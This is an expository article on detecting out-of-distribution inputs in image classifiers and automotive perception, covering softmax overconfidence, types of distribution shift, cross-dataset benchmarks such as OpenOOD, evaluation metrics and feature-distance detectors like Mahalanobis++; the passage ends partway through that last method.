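# Testing out-of-distribution detectors with one dataset against another, and extending them to driving perception

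## What a detector of unfamiliar inputs does, and why a car needs one

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs unlike the data it was trained on. Inputs of the same kind as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Ordinary training relies on what *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption, that the inputs a model receives in use will follow the same distribution as its training data. A car on public roads will eventually encounter inputs that violate this assumption.

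An image classifier trained only to recognize cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians has no correct label for a deer in the road, and it may return "car" with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) uses this example as an illustration, but real networks have made similar mistakes. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a network trained on American driving video making an overconfident prediction for a moose. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a network confidently labeling a deer "pedestrian". These are single images, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

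Collecting more data helps only to a limited extent. *NeurAll* (2019), a paper on perception models for automated driving, argues that nobody can list every object a car might encounter, and gives kangaroos, moose and obscure construction vehicles as examples.

### From logits to a warning

A classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. In a neural network the image passes through many layers of arithmetic, and near the end of them it has become a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the network has extracted. The vector is far shorter than the image: one of the crops that Nitsch's group used, 192 by 256 pixels in three colours, holds 147,456 numbers. The last layer turns the feature vector into logits, one raw number for each class, and the largest logit decides the answer. A formula called softmax then converts the logits z into positive shares that add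 up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the network gives the deer logits of 6 for car, 3 for truck, 2 for cyclist and 1 for pedestrian. Their exponentials are about 403, 20, 7 and 3, so "car" receives 93%. The shares must add up to one across the four known classes, so no share is left for "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the gaps between logits. If every logit were six lower, the result would still be 93%, although the network would have responded much more weakly to the image. The 93% therefore means "much more like a car than like a truck, a cyclist or a pedestrian", which can be true of a deer. Nitsch and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the fast growth of the exponential function, which in this example turns a gap of 3 into a ratio of 20.

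Training on the known classes does not fix this. In *VOS*, Du and colleagues drew points in a plane from three bell-shaped clusters and trained a softmax classifier to tell the clusters apart. The classifier was highly confident even in regions far from all three, because training rewarded it for separating the clusters and gave it no information about the empty space around them.

An OOD detector also gives each input a score, with a higher score meaning a more normal input. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) states the usual rule, which is to accept the input if its score reaches a chosen threshold and flag it otherwise. The largest softmax share can serve as the score, but the deer example shows how that can go wrong. Other scores use the logits before softmax, or the distance between the new feature vector and those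 of the training images.

Choosing the threshold is a separate decision. Du and colleagues describe the common practice of setting it so that a high fraction of ID data, for example 95%, passes. At 95%, the detector flags one familiar object in twenty by design, and the share of unfamiliar objects it passes has to be measured.

When the detector flags an input, Yang and colleagues want the car to warn the driver and hand over control. Nitsch's group would have it switch to a safe fallback mode, and points out that a car able to detect its perception errors can be cautious when one occurs instead of all the time. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also suggest updating the data and the model, and insist that engineers plan for the detector in the system's architecture from the start. They want its requirements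 stated in numbers, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, because engineers can't test a requirement as vague as "a robust OOD detector".

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) also describes running detectors over large stores of recorded driving to select material for training and testing. False alarms matter less there, because a dull frame wastes only a few minutes of labelling, whereas needless braking in traffic can cause a crash.

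A car may not need to recognise a solid object in its lane as unfamiliar, as long as it stops. *NeurAll*, for example, recommends finding obstacles by motion and depth, whatever they look like. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, tests whether a model reacts when an animal crosses. It adds 17 animals to the CARLA simulator, whose stock crossing scenes contain only pedestrians. Recognising the deer as unfamiliar matters more while it is still standing on the verge, because the car must predict what it will do next, and a confident label of "car" or "pedestrian" leads to the wrong prediction.

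### A deer, and a car in fog

Inputs can be unfamiliar in two ways. Under semantic shift, the input shows a class that was absent from training, like the deer. Under covariate shift, the classes are known but look different because of the camera, place, weather or image processing, like a car in fog. Yang and colleagues write X for the input and Y for its label. In their notation, covariate shift changes the distribution P(X) while the set of labels stays the same, and semantic shift changes P(Y) and P(X) with it.

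*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent axes. For a system trained to recognise cars by day, a bicycle by day is a semantic shift, a car at night is a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night is both. Breitenstein and colleagues give a bear in a residential street as an example of an unknown object. Their examples of domain changes include a city after heavy snow and a drive from continental Europe to Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. Schmidt and colleagues observe that the two kinds of shift usually also differ in spatial extent, since a new object occupies part of an otherwise ordinary image, whereas fog alters the whole image.

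The two shifts may call for different responses. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) compare a car in sunshine with a car in snow and with a deer. They want the model to reject the deer but still recognise the car in snow. A system that rejected every car in snow would fail to track traffic when the roads are slippery.

Bai's group used images of handwritten digits to show how the two aims can conflict. Clean digits were the ID data, corrupted digits stood for covariate shift, and pictures of clothing stood for semantic shift. An earlier method, WOODS, learns from an unlabelled mixture of all three and is trained to place as much of the mixture as possible on the "out" side, so its boundary fits tightly around the clean digits and leaves corrupted ones outside. The resulting classifier correctly labelled 97.88% of clean digits but only 88.10% of corrupted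 ones. Bai's group then required the clean digits to clear the boundary by a margin. Accuracy on corrupted digits rose to 96.51%, and the detector accepted even fewer clothing images than before. The conflict is therefore avoidable, at least on digits, but the remedy needs unlabelled data from the place of use that includes foreign objects. A developer who has only normal samples (ID training data) cannot apply it.

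A detector should accept the car in fog only if the classifier still works there. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, trained object detectors on 30,000 images each and measured average precision, a score that rewards finding objects without false alarms. The network trained on daytime images scored 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on darker images from other times of day. Most of this seven-point drop seems to come from the darker images being harder, because a network trained on them still scored only 25.3 on them. Less than two points seem to come from their being unfamiliar. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would not necessarily catch the errors caused by the images' difficulty.

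Safety engineers use a different boundary, the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions for which they argue that the system is safe. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show how this differs from the range of the training data. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain of a car developed for the European market. The car is supposed to handle a rare sign that is within its design domain, but the model may never have learned that sign if it appeared in very few training images. Fog thicker than the designers allowed for would justify a warning even if every object in it belonged to a known class.

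Researchers use the term OOD differently. Bai's group treats the car in snow as in-distribution for its detector, whereas Schmidt's group wants a separate branch of the system to detect changes of weather. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, uses "OOD detection" only for semantic shift and classes covariate shift under anomaly detection. Flagging the same foggy car can therefore be a false alarm in one experiment and a success in another, so researchers have to state what each test counts as OOD.

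### From one decision per image to two million

In the deer example, something had already found the animal and cropped it out of the image. Classifying a cropped object is the simplest perception task, with one image, one class and one score. A detector can also give a single score to a whole camera frame, but that score covers everything in the frame. A deer covering 100 by 100 pixels of a 2048 by 1024 frame makes up about half a percent of the image, and the rest may be an ordinary street.

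An object detection network draws a box around each object and predicts its class. Du and colleagues note that an image can be out-of-distribution in some regions and in-distribution elsewhere, so they score each predicted box separately. This suits street scenes better than scoring the whole image, but an animal gets no score if the network draws no box around it.

The same task exists for LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances and returns a cloud of points in space. The scanner in *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) turns 20 times a second and records up to 1.4 million points a second, or about 70,000 per turn. Boxes become cuboids, each with three numbers for position, three for size and one for heading. Point clouds locate objects very accurately but carry less information about what the objects are, and they thin out with distance. An annotated object in nuScenes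 can contain 12,000 points at 3 metres but no more than about a hundred at 80.

Semantic segmentation gives the most detailed output, assigning a class to every pixel. *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024) reports that images in Cityscapes, a standard dataset for the task, are 2048 by 1024 pixels. A model therefore has to classify 2,097,152 pixels per image.

A threshold that sounds strict for single crops raises many false flags at these scales. The annotated moments in nuScenes come twice per second and contain on average 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles. If a network boxed all of them and its OOD threshold passed 95% of familiar objects, it would raise between one and two false flags per moment. The same setting for pixels would flag about 105,000 familiar pixels in every Cityscapes image, roughly ten times the area of the deer. A further step must then decide which flagged pixels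 amount to an object.

### The driving datasets

Five driving datasets supply much of the material for such experiments. KITTI's project page describes a station wagon that recorded in and around one German city. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, covered 50 cities but avoided heavy rain and snow because they thought such conditions needed separate datasets. Yu and colleagues took the opposite approach with BDD100K and gathered video from tens of thousands of drivers. *Multi-modal Fusion Technology based on Vehicle Information* (2022) lists the sensors and weather conditions for Audi's A2D2 dataset, and *SSIL* (2023) names its three cities.

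| Dataset | Sensors | Place | Light and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Colour and greyscale cameras, LiDAR | Karlsruhe and surroundings, Germany | No night or rain |
| Cityscapes | Stereo camera | 50 cities, mainly in Germany | No night, heavy rain or snow |
| BDD100K | Drivers' own video cameras | New York, San Francisco Bay Area and other US regions | Day and night about equally; rain and snow |
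| nuScenes | 6 cameras, 1 LiDAR, 5 radars | Boston and Singapore | Includes night and rain |
| A2D2 | Cameras, LiDAR | Gaimersheim, Ingolstadt and Munich, Germany | Sun, cloud and rain |

Much of the difference between these datasets does not come from new kinds of object. Yu and colleagues found that a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes made mistakes even on the sky and traffic signs in their American images, although both datasets contain them.

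### The question as it stood in 2021

Most early work on OOD detection dealt with classifying whole images. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods written largely by researchers from the German car industry and its partner institutes, examines how far that work had been extended to driving. It identifies two types of detector as promising. Uncertainty-based detectors use signs that a network is unsure of its answer. Generative detectors learn to reproduce normal data and flag inputs they reproduce badly.

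The survey found only a few studies on semantic segmentation. It described two and noted that both worked pixel by pixel, with no features designed to find a whole foreign object. There was even less work on object detection, and nobody had studied the problem extensively on the standard benchmarks. Houben's group thought that extending the research to these tasks would be particularly valuable for autonomous driving, but left open whether the two families would do well there.

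Part of the gap has since closed. In October 2025, Schmidt and colleagues listed several methods for marking unknown pixels and noted that most rely on OOD data in training. But they found no benchmark, and no earlier models to compare with, for using a segmentation network to detect when a whole frame is unlike the training data, for example because of fog.

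## The standard test: one dataset as normal, another as foreign

Few developers of OOD detectors have enough examples of unexpected objects, such as deer and kangaroos, for a test, so most use a second dataset. In a cross-dataset test, one dataset supplies all the ID samples and another supplies all the OOD samples, and the detector has to tell the two apart.

### How the test runs

CIFAR-10 and SVHN are a commonly used pair. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including trucks, ships, dogs and deer. SVHN holds photographs of house numbers, sorted by digit. Images in both datasets are 32 by 32 pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the normal dataset, the test has five steps.

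1. Train a classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Give it the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which are new to it, and compute the detector's score for each.
3. Compute the same score for the SVHN images.
4. Move the threshold from the highest score down to the lowest, and record at each position what share of the CIFAR-10 images and what share of the SVHN images it accepts.
5. Condense these shares into one or two numbers that express how well the scores separate the datasets.

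The ID images have to be new to the classifier because a classifier tends to be more confident about images it trained on. It trained on none of the foreign dataset, so researchers can use all of that dataset, though they often use only its test images.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the task as sorting inputs into two groups, where a detector can err by flagging an ID input or missing an OOD one. The calculation is the same whether the OOD inputs show a new class, a corruption or a different domain. The paper also gives the best possible score, the likelihood ratio p_in(x) / p_out(x), which compares how probable an input is under each distribution. No other score catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. But this score depends on the foreign dataset as much as on the normal one, so the best score for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers differs from the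 one for telling it from pictures of textures. A developer who has only normal samples cannot compute either score.

### Where the test came from

Hendrycks and Gimpel established this test in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Earlier studies of anomaly detection with deep classifiers had often used low-quality or proprietary data. Public datasets made the experiments easy to repeat and required no extra labelling, because an image counts as OOD just because it comes from the second dataset.

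Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest softmax share as the normality score. They reported AUROC, the chance that a random ID sample gets a higher normality score than a random OOD sample. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 reached 95% against SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene. A classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, reached 96% against handwritten characters from many alphabets, but only 85% against notMNIST, which contains letters in printed typefaces. On those printed letters, the digit classifier's largest share averaged 92%. That figure is badly wrong as a probability, but the detector still worked fairly well because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and most digits received an even larger share.

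The same paper also reports tests in which some classes of one dataset are held out of training and used as OOD data. With 15 newsgroup topics as ID and five others as OOD, AUROC was only 75%. The image experiments used different data and a different classifier, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of test alone.

Other researchers soon took up the idea. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) trained networks on SVHN and tested them on CIFAR-10. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, as normal data, and cropped or shrunken pictures from several larger datasets as foreign data. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) listed the datasets typically used (the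 two CIFARs, SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN) and described the usual procedure of training on one and treating the others as foreign.

This test is still in use. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) uses CIFAR-10, SVHN and a dataset of celebrity faces in turn as the normal dataset and tests each against four others, for 12 pairs in total.

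### Five measures for ten scores

A small example shows what the usual measures capture. Suppose five ID images receive normality scores of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, and five OOD images receive 6.5, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The middle part of the threshold sweep looks like this:

| Accept scores of at least | ID accepted | OOD accepted | Average of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 20% |
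| 6.5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 30% |
| 6 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 30% |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 30% |

**AUROC** is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID samples accepted against the share of OOD samples accepted as the threshold moves. With s for the score, the area equals a probability, and ties count half:

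AUROC = P(s_ID > s_OOD) + ½ P(s_ID = s_OOD)

The example has 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID images with scores of 9, 8 and 7 score higher than all five OOD images, the one with 6 scores higher than four, and the one with 4 scores higher than three. The ID image therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, or 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

**FPR95** describes a single threshold, t₉₅, the highest one that still accepts 95% of ID samples:

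FPR95 = P(s_OOD ≥ t₉₅)

In the example, a threshold of 6 accepts four of the five ID images and one of the five OOD images. To accept at least 95% of the ID images, the detector has to accept all five. This requires lowering the threshold to 4, which also lets in two of the five OOD images, or 40%.

The name FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", fits the formula above only if ID is the "positive" class. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ID as positive, others treat OOD as positive, and a few don't state their choice. With OOD as positive, FPR95 becomes the share of ID samples flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD samples. Both versions give 40% in the example. If the highest OOD score were 8.5 instead of 6.5, the share of OOD images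 accepted would stay at 40%, but the share of ID images flagged would double to 80%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, names OOD as the positive class but sets its threshold using the ID data. AUROC avoids the problem, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of all positives that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its finds that really are positive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) computes the area by going through the distinct scores in order, from the most positive-looking to the least, and adding up precision P weighted by each gain in recall R:

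AUPR = Σⱼ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) Pⱼ

AUPR-in treats ID samples as positive, and AUPR-out treats OOD samples as positive. Both are about 0.90 in the example. If the test contained ten copies of every ID image, AUROC would stay at 0.88, but AUPR-in would rise to 0.99 and AUPR-out would fall to 0.70, with no change in the detector.

A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives in the test, so Hendrycks and Gimpel printed the chance level beside each result. In their test against SUN, two thirds of the images were foreign, so the chance level for AUPR-out was 67%. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) fixed the ratio at one OOD sample to five ID samples, which puts the chance level at about 17%. An AUPR-out of 60% would therefore be below chance in the earlier experiment and well above it in the later one.

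**Detection accuracy** is one minus the smallest weighted error over all thresholds t. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, gave both kinds of error equal weight:

Detection accuracy = 1 − minₜ { ½ P(s_ID < t) + ½ P(s_OOD ≥ t) }

The smallest average error in the table is 20%, so detection accuracy is 0.8. Three thresholds achieve it, but they would behave very differently in a car. A threshold of 7 rejects two familiar objects in five, while a threshold of 4 rejects no familiar objects but accepts two foreign objects in five. Computing detection accuracy also requires choosing the best threshold from the test data, including the foreign images, which no developer can do before deployment. Liang's group reported a related "detection error" that avoids this choice by fixing the threshold where 95% of ID samples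 pass.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports all five measures for one network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. The score it proposes uses distances between feature vectors.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC | Detection accuracy | AUPR-in | AUPR-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 67.5% | 89.9% | 85.1% | 85.4% | 94.0% |
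| Distance between features, full version | 3.6% | 99.1% | 95.8% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The same softmax-share scores give an AUPR-out of 94% and an FPR95 of 67.5%. The AUPR-out makes the detector look better than it is because SVHN has 26,032 test images to CIFAR-10's 10,000, so random guessing would get about 72%. The FPR95 means that a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepts about two-thirds of SVHN's house numbers.

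The result also depends on the network. In the 2017 paper, a detector using the largest softmax share from an older type of network let through 86.3% of SVHN images. When the same group swapped the datasets and trained on SVHN, the detector let through 52.6% of CIFAR-10 images. A published figure therefore applies to a particular network, score, and ordered pair of datasets.

### Fixed splits in OpenOOD

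By 2022 the choice of dataset pairs had become a problem. In *OpenOOD* (2022), Yang, Wang and colleagues complained that some papers reported only datasets on which their methods did well. They also noted that scores on some benchmarks exceeded 99%, so further gains meant little. They published a shared codebase with fixed benchmarks, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues revised in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023).

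Zhang's group charted the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers from leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences and found no consistent pattern, even after the first OpenOOD came out. Several papers used foreign images with known flaws. Two papers that both report an average for CIFAR-10 may therefore have averaged over different foreign datasets.

OpenOOD v1.5 prescribes the following combinations:

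| ID dataset | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K, or 200 of its classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 other classes of the larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO contains 5,879 hand-picked images.

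The benchmark also specifies which images to use for each purpose. For CIFAR-10, Zhang's group set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories for tuning a detector's settings, so that nobody needs to tune on the images used to score it. If a method trains on foreign images, their categories must not appear among the foreign test images, an overlap that the first OpenOOD allowed. The group also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images because their content overlapped with the ID classes.

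Near OOD data is meant to be harder to detect than far OOD data. Liang's group had found that detection tended to get worse as the foreign dataset became statistically closer to the normal one. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang's group sorted the foreign datasets by content. Near datasets show particular objects, as CIFAR does, and far datasets show digits, textures or scenes. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 varied classes, which made sorting by content unclear, so the group instead sorted its foreign datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them.

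On ImageNet-1K, the maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 76.0% for near OOD and 85.2% for far OOD, but a gap like this follows from how the groups were formed. Where content defined the groups, the gap was smaller on CIFAR-10 (88.0% for near and 90.7% for far) and slightly reversed on CIFAR-100 (80.3% and 77.8%). "Far" therefore reliably describes what the images show, at least for CIFAR, but it does not always indicate how easily a detector finds them.

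OpenOOD v1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" version of its ImageNet benchmarks, which adds images with covariate shift that the detector should accept as ID. These are ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of digital corruption, pictures of known classes in other styles, and a newly sampled test set. With the largest softmax share as the score, AUROC on near OOD fell from 76.0% in the standard version to 60.8% in the full-spectrum version, although the detector and the foreign images were the same. Driving is closer to the full-spectrum version, because a car must keep recognising other cars in fog.

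Researchers still use these splits. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), for example, follows OpenOOD's near and far groups exactly and uses the CIFAR networks that OpenOOD published. Using the same splits makes detectors comparable, but it doesn't make the test resemble road conditions.

### One foreign object in a thousand

A deployed detector needs one threshold, which its developer must choose before any foreign objects appear. Humblot-Renaux and her co-authors showed how much this can increase errors by testing ODIN, the detector introduced by Liang's group, on a CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the foreign dataset. AUROC was 89.9%. With a threshold chosen on the test data, the detector wrongly flagged 18.5% of CIFAR-10 images and missed 18.5% of SVHN images. When they instead set the threshold to flag 5% of CIFAR-10 images, without using SVHN,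 it missed 50.9% of SVHN images.

A detector may also flag more than the planned 5% of normal inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that detectors whose thresholds were set on ID training data flagged 1.94 times as many normal test inputs as intended, which would turn a planned 5% into almost 10%.

AUROC also doesn't measure how much room for error the threshold has. If every ID image scored 0.51 and every OOD image 0.49, AUROC would be 100%, just as it would with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages the two error rates over all thresholds between 0 and 1, so lower values are better. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN had a higher AUROC than a rival detector, 99.1% against 97.4%, but a worse AUTC, 33.6% against 26.4%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that stretching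 or squeezing the scores changes AUTC even when it changes none of the detector's possible decisions. Part of ODIN's disadvantage may therefore come from the scale of its scores.

The largest difference between the test and the road is probably the share of foreign objects. In a cross-dataset test, this share depends on the sizes of the two datasets and is often half or more. Suppose that on the road one object in 1,000 is foreign, and that a detector flags 80% of foreign objects and 5% of normal ones. Among 100,000 objects, it flags 80 of the 100 foreign ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only about 1.6% of its 5,075 alarms are correct.

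*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula. With π for the share of foreign objects, and with "flagged" meaning the share of each group that the detector flags:

share of alarms that are right = π × flagged_OOD / (π × flagged_OOD + (1 − π) × flagged_ID)

In a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD samples, π is one half, and 94% of the same detector's alarms would be right. AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on π. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, this detector would have an AUROC of about 96%, which is excellent on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel give but call debatable.

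When foreign samples are rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the share of foreign samples caught. *Fusion Under Component Failure* compared a single detector with an ensemble, with 1% of samples foreign. About 57% of the single detector's alarms were right, but only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

In the road example, a detector that catches 80% of the foreign objects can flag at most about one normal object in 1,250 if half of its alarms are to be right. FPR95 uses a threshold that flags one normal object in 20. AUROC includes the stricter thresholds this example requires, but they account for less than a thousandth of its area.

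## Detectors built from normal samples only

Developers have so few out-of-distribution (OOD) examples that a detector that needs only normal samples is attractive. "Normal samples only" can mean several things. In the loosest sense, the detector is not trained on OOD data. A stricter sense also rules out using OOD data to choose the detector's settings. The strictest sense also requires that the backbone, the network that supplies the features, was not pretrained on OOD data.

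ODIN, the detector from Liang's group, meets only the loosest condition. It trains on no foreign images, but it has two settings. One is a temperature T, which divides the logits before softmax:

pₖ(x; T) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

One of ODIN's two settings is the size of a small change it makes to the pixels to raise the largest softmax share. The original Mahalanobis detector from Lee's group also has settings. Zhang and colleagues point out that both groups chose their settings using test samples, including foreign ones. When tuned on OpenOOD v1.5's separate tuning images, ODIN reached an AUROC of 82.9% for near OOD on CIFAR-10, below the 88.0% of the plain softmax share it was meant to improve. The original experiments used different networks and foreign datasets, so tuning may not fully explain the reversal.

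The images that OpenOOD reserves for tuning are still real out-of-distribution images. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) avoids them by tuning on training images mixed with pictures of random noise. Detectors that use the largest softmax probability, and some that use feature distances, have no settings to tune, so they don't need such images.

Pretraining is harder to control. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared 54 networks on ImageNet-OOD, a foreign dataset drawn from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many classes absent from ImageNet-1K. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K detected these images much better than other networks of nearly the same accuracy, because they had already seen the "unknown" classes.

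*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) suggests how large the effect of pretraining can be. With one type of network, the same detector missed 36.2% of foreign images when the network had trained on ImageNet-1K alone, and 18.8% when it had trained on ImageNet-21K first. The network's classification accuracy rose only from 86.1% to 88.2%. Some of the improvement in detection probably comes from richer features in general, but these figures can't separate that from the effect of having seen the foreign classes during pretraining.

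A backbone pretrained on web photographs has probably already seen deer and kangaroos. That may make the car safer, but a test with deer as the unknown class then gives little information about objects that are new to the backbone. In an extreme case, Rouzoumka and colleagues used a network trained on CIFAR-10 throughout their main experiment, even when CIFAR-10 was the foreign data and house numbers or faces were the normal data. They define "foreign" relative to a reference set, not to the backbone's training data, and they repeated the experiment with a network trained on faces.

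### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detectors use only the logits z:

- largest softmax share: s(x) = maxₖ pₖ
- largest logit: s(x) = maxₖ zₖ
- energy score: s(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

For the deer with logits of 6, 3, 2 and 1, the largest softmax share is 0.93, the largest logit is 6 and the energy score is 6.07. Lowering every logit by six leaves the softmax share unchanged but reduces the other two scores to 0 and 0.07, so they also depend on how strongly the network responds. The three are closely related, since the logarithm of the largest softmax share equals the largest logit minus the energy score.

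In OpenOOD v1.5's ImageNet-1K tests, this extra information raised AUROC on far OOD by more than four points but made almost no difference on near OOD.

These scores fail when the network is unsure about an ordinary image or confident about a foreign one. Many ImageNet photographs show objects of several classes, so the network is rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs alone with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was only about 60%. They also trained a small network only on cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs "truck" about as confidently as it did real trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three foreign datasets, the softmax share missed 66.5% of foreign images on average at the usual threshold, and the other output scores did little better.

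Some detectors alter the features before computing the logits. ReAct caps unusually large values, and ASH removes many small ones and may rescale the rest. These changes can work well on one network and ruin the detector on another. ASH had the best results on ImageNet-1K among the post hoc detectors in OpenOOD v1.5, which used a ResNet-50, an older type of image network. But across the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested, ASH let through 90.7% of foreign images on average, compared with the 95% that random scores would let through.

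### Distances between features

Feature-based detectors measure how far a new feature vector φ(x) lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector first computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and then one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how the features vary and vary together around those means:

Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (φ(xᵢ) − μ_c)(φ(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ

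For a new image it computes a squared distance to each class and takes the smallest:

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

s(x) = −min_c d_c(x)

Multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ shrinks distances in directions where normal samples vary a lot and stretches them where normal samples vary little. Suppose there are two features and one class with its mean at (0, 0). Both features have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so they usually rise and fall together. For a point (a, b), the formula becomes

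d = (5a² − 8ab + 5b²) / 9

| Point | Euclidean distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 3) | 4.24 | 2 |
| B = (2, −2) | 2.83 | 8 |

A is more unusual than B by Euclidean distance, but B is more unusual by Mahalanobis distance because it doesn't fit the correlation between the two features. If the normal samples followed a two-dimensional bell curve, 95% of them would have a squared Mahalanobis distance below about 6, so a detector set to pass 95% of normal samples would accept A and flag B.

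Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors and compares only their directions:

s(x) = max_c φ(x)ᵀμ_c / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖μ_c‖)

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It scales all feature vectors to length one, and its score is the negative distance from the input's vector to the k-th closest training vector. It must store the training vectors and search them for every new input. Zhang's group counts it among the detectors that can take orders of magnitude longer than computing a softmax score, which matters for a car that scores many objects per second.

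The Mahalanobis detector assumes that the features of each class follow a bell curve and that all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein found networks whose features violate both assumptions. With one of them, a SwinV2-B with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the detector accepted as normal 58.2% of the images in NINCO, the hand-picked foreign dataset. With a different network that had only 84.5% accuracy, it accepted 31.3%.

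The cause was the length of the feature vectors. For SwinV2-B, lengths varied far more than a Gaussian distribution allows, both within and between classes, and images with short vectors got small distances whether they were normal or out-of-distribution. Black or single-coloured images produce little activity in a network, so they tend to have short vectors. The SwinV2 detector failed on 10 of 17 simple kinds of artificial image that should be easy to detect, where failing meant accepting at least 10% of the images of that kind as normal.

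Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

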